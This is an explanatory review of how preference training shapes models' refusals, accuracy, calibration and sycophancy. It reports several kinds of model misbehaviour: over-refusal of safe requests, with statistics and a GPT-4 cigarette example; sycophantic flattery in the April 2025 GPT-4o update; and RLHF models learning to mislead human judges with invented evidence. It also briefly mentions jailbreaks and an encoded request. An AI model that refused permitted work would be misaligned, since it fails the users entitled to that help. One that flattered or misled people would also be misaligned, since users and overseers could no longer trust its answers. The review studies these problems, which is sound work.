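*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, tested models at successive stages of training. Base models almost never refused, while their instruction-tuned versions refused reliably, and the paper concludes that models acquire most of their safety during instruction tuning. However, that stage can include preference training. Meta had applied DPO to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested.

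The same project built comparisons for DPO from a fine-tuned model's own answers. Most harmful prompts produced no usable pair because the model never complied, so there was no bad answer to compare with the refusal. Once SFT has taught a model to refuse a request every time, comparisons of its own answers can teach it little more about whether to refuse.

*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) proposes a different safety method but includes SFT and DPO for comparison. The first two columns of figures below show harmful compliance on two sets of harmful prompts. The last shows how many of 210 safe but suspicious-looking requests each model answered:

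| Model | Harmful compliance, HarmBench | Harmful compliance, WildGuardTest | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 4.69% | 15.49% | 96.80% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 25.63% | 36.45% | 99.60% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 1.56% | 10.15% | 90.80% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 3.13% | 0.67% | 28.40% |

The Mistral model trained with DPO helped with far more harmful requests than the SFT model. The Llama model trained with DPO almost never helped with the harmful requests in WildGuardTest, but it also failed to answer most of the safe ones. DPO alone can't explain such opposite results, and differences in the starting models or the training data may matter more.

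A single safety average could hide this pattern. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports such an average after SFT, after DPO and for the finished model. The average combines how often the model refuses harmful requests and answers safe ones with its scores on a test of social bias and a test of hazardous knowledge on which wrong answers count as safer. It could therefore rise after DPO for reasons unrelated to how the model handles harmful requests.

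The choice of comparisons used in training affects safety results. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO, one on 5,406 filtered pairs of contrasting answers and the other on a larger preference dataset. The smaller, filtered set gave better safety results.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found more distinct effects from the two stages in Hausa, a West African language. A model fine-tuned on the project's highest-quality examples wrongly refused 40.5% of safe prompts. Adding DPO reduced this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. The paper attributes the improvement to comparisons that rank a refusal above a compliant answer. Such comparisons could explain why the model kept refusing harmful prompts, but it is less clear why they would make it refuse fewer safe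 ones.

The quality of the refusals fell sharply at the same time. After DPO, 94% to 95% of them received a low rating. DPO trains a model to favor one answer over another, so the training did not reward it for keeping its Hausa fluent.

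## Unnecessary refusals and the replies that replaced them

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse safe ones that look similar. For example, OpenAI reported that an early version of GPT-4, when asked "Where do I find cheap cigarettes?", replied that it could not explain how to obtain "illegal or harmful products, including cheap cigarettes". A later version warned against smoking but then suggested discount tobacco shops, duty-free shops and online sellers.

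### How refusal spreads

Comparisons on one prompt also change a reward model's scores on others. Suppose judges always prefer a refusal when someone asks where to buy cocaine. A question about where to buy cigarettes has the same form and also concerns a harmful product. Unless the data includes similar questions where judges prefer an answer to a refusal, the reward model is likely to score refusals highly on both.

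OpenAI did not trace the cigarette reply to particular comparisons, but its researchers later saw this kind of failure in an experiment. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, collected human comparisons for several thousand safety-related prompts, some harmful and some safe. Only a third of the data for safe prompts included a low-ranked refusal, so refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones.

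The reward model trained on this data scored refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers. After PPO, the policy earned a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the test. The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

To correct the imbalance, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The retrained policy no longer refused everything, but in a later test it still declined about 15% of safe requests, compared with 2% for a policy trained only to be helpful.

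### Over-refusal in 2024 and early 2025

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes two measures that the company used for its models at the time. An automatic grader checks whether replies break OpenAI's content policy, and whether the model answers safe requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from early 2025, gives results for three models. Here they are as error rates:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
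|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, standard prompts | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Unsafe replies, harder prompts | 17% | 8% | 15% |
| Unsafe replies, WildChat (real chatbot conversations) | 5.5% | 2% | 2% |
| Over-refusal, standard prompts | 29% | 21% | 29% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 11% | 8% | 15% |

On the standard prompts, all three models refused safe requests far more often than they gave unsafe replies. OpenAI called setting accurate refusal boundaries "an ongoing challenge".

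These rates are hard to compare across documents. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, gives over-refusal rates of 16% for o3 and 19% for o4-mini on its standard test. It lists o1 at 14%, whereas the GPT-4.5 document lists it at 21%. A change in the prompts, the grader or the version of o1 could explain the difference.

### GPT-4's rule-based reward models

The extra graders in GPT-4's RLHF, which OpenAI called rule-based reward models, were copies of GPT-4 that received the policy's reply, usually with the user's prompt, and a set of rules written by people. They then sorted the reply into one of four classes:

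- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- a reply containing disallowed content
- a safe reply that does not refuse

The reward depended on the prompt as well as the class. The policy earned a reward for refusing prompts that asked for harmful content and for answering prompts from a set known to be safe. The cigarette question would belong to the safe set, so a refusal would earn less reward than an answer, however politely the model phrased it.

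OpenAI did not report what these classifiers achieved apart from its other changes to GPT-4's training.

### Rules as part of the reward

Mu and colleagues tested a more detailed version of this idea against human comparisons. They thought ordinary labelling instructions left too much to personal judgement. In one experiment, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

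Their method, rule-based rewards, breaks a policy into short statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "complies with the request". A grading model judges each statement, and the program records the probability it gives to "yes". The reward is then

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × P(statement 1) + w₂ × P(statement 2) + …

The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons with no unsafe requests. Each weight w can be positive or negative. The program uses different statements and weights for prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer.

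To find the weights, a model writes four replies of known quality to each prompt. For a harmful request, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with disallowed content. The program then minimises this loss over pairs of replies:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse reply − total reward of better reply)

The loss reaches zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. Suppose, for the request to hack into a neighbour's wifi, that the weights are +1.5 for refusing, −1 for criticising the user and −2 for complying:

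| Reply | Helpfulness score | Points from rules | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of cracking tools | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brief, polite refusal | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the list highest. With the rules added, the polite refusal scores highest and each reply scores one point above the next, so the loss is zero. Each type of prompt has only about 20 weights, which a laptop can fit in minutes. People had to label only 518 replies, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

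They trained three large policies with PPO and had members of their own team rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them:

| Training | Replies free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it weights them equally. A developer who cared mainly about preventing harm might still choose the model trained on human comparisons.

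The figures for disallowed content also look high because the paper calculates them over all replies, including those to safe requests. On 790 unsafe WildChat prompts, 69% of the helpful-only model's replies were free of disallowed content, compared with 96% for rule-based rewards and nearly 100% for human comparisons. The automatic grader for that test used the same kind of statements as the training, but two separate safety classifiers ranked the models in the same order.

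The human-data model's over-refusal may be due as much to that dataset as to human feedback in general, because the researchers had already found an imbalance in the data. When they added the rules to the human-data reward model in a smaller experiment, over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points. The grader's accuracy also matters. The largest grader judged about 94% of statements correctly and the smallest only 44%, and policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests.

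### Reasoning over a written policy

In the methods described so far, only the people or models that produce the rewards are given the safety policy, and the model being trained has to infer the rules from the rewards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI used this method for its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1.

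The procedure has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, a program adds the relevant part of the policy. The model writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then an answer. A grader that can read the policy filters out poor results.
3. The program removes the policy text from the prompts, and SFT trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it. The model therefore has to learn what the policy contains.
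4. In reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the policy supplies the reward.

This is a form of AI feedback, and people don't have to write or label the answers. In OpenAI's main example, a user encodes a request by replacing each letter with another and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model works out that the user wants an untraceable payment method to avoid the police, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

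OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that o1 resisted more jailbreaks from StrongREJECT and refused fewer safe prompts from XSTest. The XSTest improvement over GPT-4o was small in the later GPT-4.5 document, with o1 refusing 8% of safe prompts and GPT-4o refusing 11%. Since o1 was also a stronger reasoner, comparing the two finished models doesn't show how much the safety training contributed.

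In the full paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) report experiments that separate the training stages. They found that SFT on the reasoning gave the model a strong starting point and reinforcement learning then refined how it reasoned about safety.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thought the method worked for this purpose but noted that the jailbreaks tested were designed for models without it. Attackers could develop new ones aimed at the model's reasoning. Mowshowitz also distinguished following rules from choosing the right ones. If the policy bans too much, a model that applies it faithfully will refuse too much. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes some of the unsafe behaviour that remains after this training to the base model.

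### Rewarding the answer instead of the refusal

Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first used it, still trained the model to choose between complying and refusing. That choice is difficult for dual-use requests, which have both innocent and harmful uses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused outright the one that sounded more dangerous.

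Refusal training makes the model classify requests by the user's likely intent. If it classifies a dual-use request as innocent, an attacker gets full instructions, and if it classifies the request as malicious, a student or engineer gets nothing. But the danger often depends on how detailed the answer is. A general explanation might help the student while giving the attacker little.

The researchers, at OpenAI, therefore changed what the training rewards. In their method, safe completions, SFT examples show the model three ways to respond: answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or refuse with a reason and an alternative. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how safe the answer is and another how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The program multiplies the two:

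reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Suppose a user asks how people break into home wifi networks, without saying why:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Overview of common weaknesses and how to fix them | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |

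If the user had asked how to hack the neighbour's network, the overview might score lower for safety, and a refusal that suggested asking for the password could get the highest reward. Because the program multiplies the scores, an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. Safe RLHF instead subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward, so a somewhat harmful answer can still outscore a safer one if it is helpful enough.

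OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The old version required the model to refuse any request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but must refuse anyone who states an intention to cause harm.

### Safe completions against refusal training

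Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe completions. They kept everything else the same, including the amount of safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, generating four replies to each. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, and judged whether each reply was safe. It also rated the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4.

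The safe-completion model gave safer replies to dual-use prompts and was about equally safe on the others, though it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Its unsafe replies tended to be less harmful because they contained fewer usable details.

Helpfulness rose slightly on dual-use prompts and on benign ones, where over-refusal matters most. It rose by more than one point on malicious prompts, partly because the scale gives a flat refusal 1 and a reply with safety advice 2.

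People then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's reply in 30%, with the rest tied. They also preferred the safe-completion model when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

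This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two released models, because the two versions differed only in their safety training. It still can't show how much of the benefit came from the new reward, because the SFT examples also changed.

OpenAI used safe completions in GPT-5, and the paper also compares that model's reasoning version with o3. GPT-5's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These larger differences could reflect GPT-5's greater ability as well as its safety training.

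Other researchers want to improve refusals without having the model give partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses.

### Refusals in the models of 2026

Developers still train models to refuse, but they now add other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, separate classifiers that monitor for misuse, and later detection of abuse. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the increase. The model might recognise attacks better, or it might refuse more security questions in general.

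The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) indicates that OpenAI still uses both refusals and safe completions. It warns, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, that training a model to respond in these ways can make it look less capable on tests of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it estimates the most the model might be able to do.

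Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The models had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its chat service gives the model, rather than through preference training. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 now tends to raise concerns about the user's goal earlier in the conversation when requests are suspicious.

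Outside tests of Fable 5 found many more refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of the long tasks in another test, Agents' Last Exam.

These results are consistent with Anthropic's low rates because they cover different topics and the refusals come from a different source. Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, explained that separate classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A tester who counts each switch as a refusal is therefore mostly measuring the classifiers.

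System cards describe finished systems like these and seldom show which training step produced a result. They help readers judge what a user will encounter, but a low over-refusal rate in a system card is weak evidence that a particular training method works.

### How much refusal is right

Part of the disagreement about refusals concerns how to weigh rare, serious harm against frequent, smaller benefits. Suppose a share p of the people who ask a certain question want to cause harm. Let H be the average harm that an answer to one of them would add, and B the average benefit to each of the others. Refusing everyone does more good than answering everyone if

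p × H > (1 − p) × B

If the harm from answering a malicious asker (H) is 1,000 times the benefit from answering a legitimate one (B), refusal is better once more than about one asker in 1,000 is malicious. If H and B are equal, refusal is better only if more than half of askers are malicious. Nearly everyone can agree that the cigarette question should be answered, because the potential harm is small. People may disagree about a detailed question on viruses because nobody knows H or the share of malicious askers (p) with much confidence.

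The case for caution is strongest where H could be very large. Yuan and colleagues note that a seemingly harmless biology question can draw out highly dangerous details, and that attackers often pose as students or security researchers. Anthropic makes a similar argument about cybersecurity. Because Fable 5.1 is more capable in that area, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". It reports fewer of these mistakes than Fable 5 made at launch, but expects more than with Opus 5.

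One reason to answer is that mistaken refusals do harm, which can affect some groups more than others. OpenAI warned in its GPT-4 documentation that a biased classifier might pass a harmless love story about a heterosexual couple but flag a similar one with queer characters. Refusals can also block legitimate teaching and research. And if an attacker could easily find the same information elsewhere, an answer adds little harm, which is why one criterion in OpenAI's newer policy is whether a reply makes the act materially easier.

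Safe completions reduce the conflict by lowering H while keeping some of B. Another approach is to estimate p for each user. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Most users avoid these extra refusals, but anyone flagged by mistake will get more unnecessary ones.

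Anthropic limits the downside of caution in a different way, by switching to an older model so that the user still gets an answer. The company's early data showed no switch in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure covers all users, however, and the switches mainly affect people who work in biology and cybersecurity, for whom the classifiers may trigger one on almost every question.

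## What preference training did to factual accuracy

The developers of the early assistants reported gains in accuracy, even though a judgement that one answer is better than another contains little information about the world.

### InstructGPT's two tests

Ouyang and colleagues measured InstructGPT's accuracy in two ways, which summaries of the paper often confuse. One used closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the prompt contains all the information needed for the answer. Contractors marked whether each answer contained information that was not in the prompt. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

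This figure measures how closely a model keeps to a text, which requires little knowledge of the model's own. If a summary of an article about Canberra adds the year parliament moved there, the addition counts as made up even if the year is right.

The other test was TruthfulQA, which supplies no source text, so the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. The gain over GPT-3 was only "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did not improve. The larger models improved even without an instruction to be truthful. They were also better than GPT-3 at following a prompt to reply "I have no comment" when unsure.

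Both comparisons are between a model trained with SFT and PPO and a model trained with neither. The paper's chart of how often models made up information also includes models trained only with SFT, which did so less often than the models trained with PPO. On closed-domain tasks, then, the improvement came from imitating the contractors' example answers, and reinforcement learning reversed part of it.

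Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that InstructGPT could hedge too much. When asked a simple question, it sometimes said there was no single answer and listed several, even when one was fairly clearly right. They had told contractors to reward humility about what a model knows, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging from the contractors' judgments. InstructGPT also sometimes accepted a false premise in a question, probably because few training prompts contained one.

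### Anthropic's models and GPT-4

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that RLHF improved large models' scores on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, and that larger models gained more. The researchers thought their models had become somewhat more honest because they had asked workers to reward only helpful and honest answers. But honesty was not their focus, and they expected other techniques to teach it more effectively, since many sources of truth don't depend on human judgement.

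They also compared RLHF models with their base models on seven general tests of language and knowledge. The two largest models did better after RLHF on every test except TriviaQA, the set of open-ended trivia questions. Small models did worse on a wide range of tests.

OpenAI reported bigger gains for GPT-4 in 2023. The model improved greatly on TruthfulQA after RLHF, though test questions in the training data might partly explain this. It also scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on internal factual tests that OpenAI had designed to draw out errors. The comparison with GPT-3.5, like OpenAI's safety comparisons, is between two whole systems, so it is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF.

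### Whether the training adds knowledge

Preference training can make answers more accurate without teaching the model any facts. Suppose a base model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Canberra" a probability of 60% and "Sydney" 35%. Judges who know the capital prefer "Canberra", and training shifts probability towards it. The reward model may also learn to favour the kind of answer found in an encyclopedia over popular errors, which would help with questions that no judge saw. Training can also change how the model expresses uncertainty, so that it writes "I think it's Canberra" instead of stating a guess as fact.

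Teaching a new fact this way is much harder. A model that has never learned an obscure person's birthday will guess the right date about once in 365 attempts. The reward model probably hasn't learned the date either, so it can't pick out the correct attempt. Even a judge that could look up the date would teach only one fact at a time.

If this account is right, preference training should barely change scores on knowledge tests but could change TruthfulQA scores a lot, because the model has often learned both the truth and the misconception that a TruthfulQA question targets. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 supports the first prediction. The base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of professional and academic exams, and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

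Anthropic's results support the same conclusion. Its two largest RLHF models outscored their base models when the prompt contained only the question, but scored about the same as them when the prompt also included a few worked examples. The examples show a base model what kind of answer the test requires. RLHF had apparently taught the models to give that kind of answer without examples, which raises their scores without adding knowledge.

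In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from base models through SFT and DPO to the released assistants. Training after the base model changed accuracy by a few points on three of the four question sets, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. On TruthfulQA, it changed accuracy by up to 17 points.

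Preference training can also lower a TruthfulQA score. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), standard DPO lowered the share of questions on which the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 picked the true answer from 50.0% to 47.2%. The paper cites this as confirmation that preference training harms accuracy unless it includes labels for factual correctness. But its table also shows that when the model had first gone through SFT on factually correct examples, standard DPO raised its score from 39.3% to 45.2%. The effect of DPO seems to depend on the training that came just before it.

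Results on open-ended trivia look worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five released assistants on about 22,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, many of them about obscure subjects. All five were 7.6 to 10.7 percentage points less accurate than their base models. This matches the exception Anthropic reported for TriviaQA four years earlier. But the assistants had also gone through SFT and other training, so the drop can't be attributed to preference training alone. The drop also doesn't prove that the models lost the facts, because a chat model may phrase answers in ways that suit the test less well.

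### GPT-4's calibration

OpenAI reported that RLHF significantly hurt the calibration of GPT-4's token probabilities. On a subset of MMLU, the model's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.007 before the training to 0.074 after it.

Many readers took the plot to mean that RLHF had damaged the model's ability to judge how likely its answers were to be correct. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, offered another interpretation in an online discussion of GPT-4's release. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to answer A and 20% to answer B. A user would want it to reply "A" every time, or better still "probably A", rather than "A" 80% of the time and "B" the rest.

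A base model's probabilities describe what text is likely to come next, so with a suitable prompt they also work as estimates of which answer is right. After RLHF, they describe what the model will say, and training rewards it for saying whatever judges will rate highest. It should therefore put nearly all its probability on its best answer. Take 100 questions on which the model's best answer has an 80% chance of being right:

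| | Probability on the best answer | Right answers | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 80 | 0 points |
| After RLHF | 99% | 80 | 19 points |

Both versions choose the same answers and know the same things, but the second looks badly overconfident.

Under the formula for the ideal policy, if the reward model scores A 0.6 higher than B and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(6), or about 400. A model that began at 80% for A would end at 99.9%.

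Christiano's argument shows that the plot doesn't necessarily mean the model lost knowledge, but a program that uses the model's probabilities to decide when to call in a person would still be misled. Others in the discussion thought a well-designed reward for factual questions should keep the probabilities accurate. One pointed out that the argument doesn't explain why, in OpenAI's plot, answers with a probability of 10% to 40% were much better calibrated than those at 60% to 90%.

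The plot also doesn't cover the confidence a model states when a user asks how sure it is. Christiano expected this stated confidence to be much less accurate than a base model's token probabilities, but thought RLHF would make little difference to it.

### Firmer answers in open models

Yao and colleagues found a similar change across several model families. They measured a model's confidence in its answer as the gap between the log probabilities of its top two choices. Post-training widened this gap by a factor of two to twenty. On MMLU, each released model assigned at least half of its answers a probability of 89% or more, well above its accuracy.

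Some of the models had a public version from each training stage, so the researchers could see when this happened. In OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, the lead grew with SFT, again with DPO and again in the final stage. In Tülu 3, from the same institute, it grew with SFT and DPO and then stopped growing. Preference training added to a change that SFT had started.

Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%. Base models gave such answers to 0.2% to 0.5% of the questions, and released assistants to 2.5% to 9.3%. The counts for some models differ between the paper's tables, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the assistants' rate is higher in all of them.

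They attribute most of the rise to the training itself, and tested this by removing the chat format from the prompt. For Mistral 7B, the assistant's confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, still far above the base model's 63. But for Llama 3 8B they fell from 637 to 108, so most of that model's extra errors depended on the format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that chat models are also significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

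Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of preference training by training the Mistral assistant with standard DPO for up to ten passes through the data. The assistant made about 1,600 confident errors both before the training and after one pass. After eight passes it made 2,409, and its accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. They attribute this to DPO, which never stops widening the gap between the probabilities of two answers, even if the model has no basis for telling which is right. Developers usually stop after a few passes at most, so the experiment is better evidence about too much DPO than about ordinary training.

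The errors were also hard to detect. When the researchers drew ten more answers to each question an assistant had confidently answered wrong, it gave the same false answer in 68% of cases. A method that measures disagreement between repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well in base models, scoring 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.51 in the assistants. Even if the assistants have as much knowledge as the base models, it is harder to tell from their answers when they are guessing.

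### Rewards for agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested five leading AI assistants for it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), and all five gave way to users' views in several kinds of task.

They then examined whether human preferences could be responsible. In existing comparison data, judges were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one. When the researchers optimised answers against a reward model, the answers became less truthful in some tests.

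A small bias in the reward can make a model much more likely to agree with a user's error. Suppose a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the starting model agrees 2% of the time and otherwise says "Canberra". If the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher and β is 0.1, the odds of agreement increase by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. The optimal policy would then agree about 75% of the time.

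*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process mathematically for prompts in which the user takes a false position. It uses both the strength of the KL penalty and the number of samples in best-of-n as measures of how hard training pushes towards high rewards. In this analysis, preference training can also reduce sycophancy. If the reward model scores the correction 0.5 higher than agreement, the rate of agreement falls from 2% to about 0.01%. Whether training makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on which answer the judges tended to reward.

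### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later said the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days after its release.

OpenAI at first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, it said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

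Before the update's release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release specifically checked for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since a user who presses a button right after reading an answer is judging how it feels. But the company changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. The main reward signal it credited with restraining sycophancy was also part of its preference training, so even by OpenAI's account the problem was a particular reward and its weight, rather than preference training as a whole.

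### Answers that convince without being right

Judges may also approve of a wrong answer because they can't find the mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what RLHF does in that situation. They used a standard training procedure and didn't ask the models to mislead anyone. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct computer program.

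After RLHF, people judged more of the models' answers correct, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs. On the reading questions, the models had learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests people tried.

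The time limit probably affected these figures, because people with more time would find more errors. But labelers who produce training data also work quickly, so the limit is fairly realistic. In this experiment, approval rose without any improvement in accuracy, which is a serious problem for any evaluation based on human approval, including the win rates that many early papers reported.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested whether a model trained to satisfy users still bases its claims on the information it has. The model received positive, negative or no information and then made a claim to the user. Cramér's V, a measure of how closely the claims followed the information, fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 afterwards, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

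The model's beliefs, which the paper tested separately with multiple-choice questions, held up much better than its claims. This supports the view that preference training mostly changes what a model says, and shows that the change can be for the worse. The training in this experiment rewarded immediate user satisfaction, much like the thumbs-up data in the GPT-4o update, so the result may not apply to rewards from careful labelers.

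### Where sycophancy enters training

These studies led many researchers to blame preference training for sycophancy, but few had tested models from before that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did so with three open models whose developers had released a version from every stage. They used three tests:

- *pushback*: how often the model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after the user objects
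- *opinion*: how often it sides with views that the user has stated on politics, philosophy or language research
- *social*: how often its advice on personal matters validates the user, avoids clear guidance or accepts a doubtful premise

Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
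| Pushback: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

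Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others by a similar amount. The score rose by an average of about 0.3 points across all nine. SFT had far larger effects, especially on the social test. The largest increase after SFT was in OLMo 3's opinion score, which rose by nearly 12 points during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, after preference training had ended.

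Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. In all three models, the four datasets that triggered it most were SFT datasets. They caution that this suggests a cause but does not prove one.

The study is good evidence that sycophancy can arise without preference training, but it doesn't rule out that some forms of that training increase it. All three models used DPO or a closely related method. None used reinforcement learning against a reward model built from human choices, the method used to train the assistants that Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested.

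### Influence and firmness

Yao and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from partly because they measure it by how often an answer changes. That number depends both on how strongly the user's claim influences the model and on how strongly the model favored its original answer.

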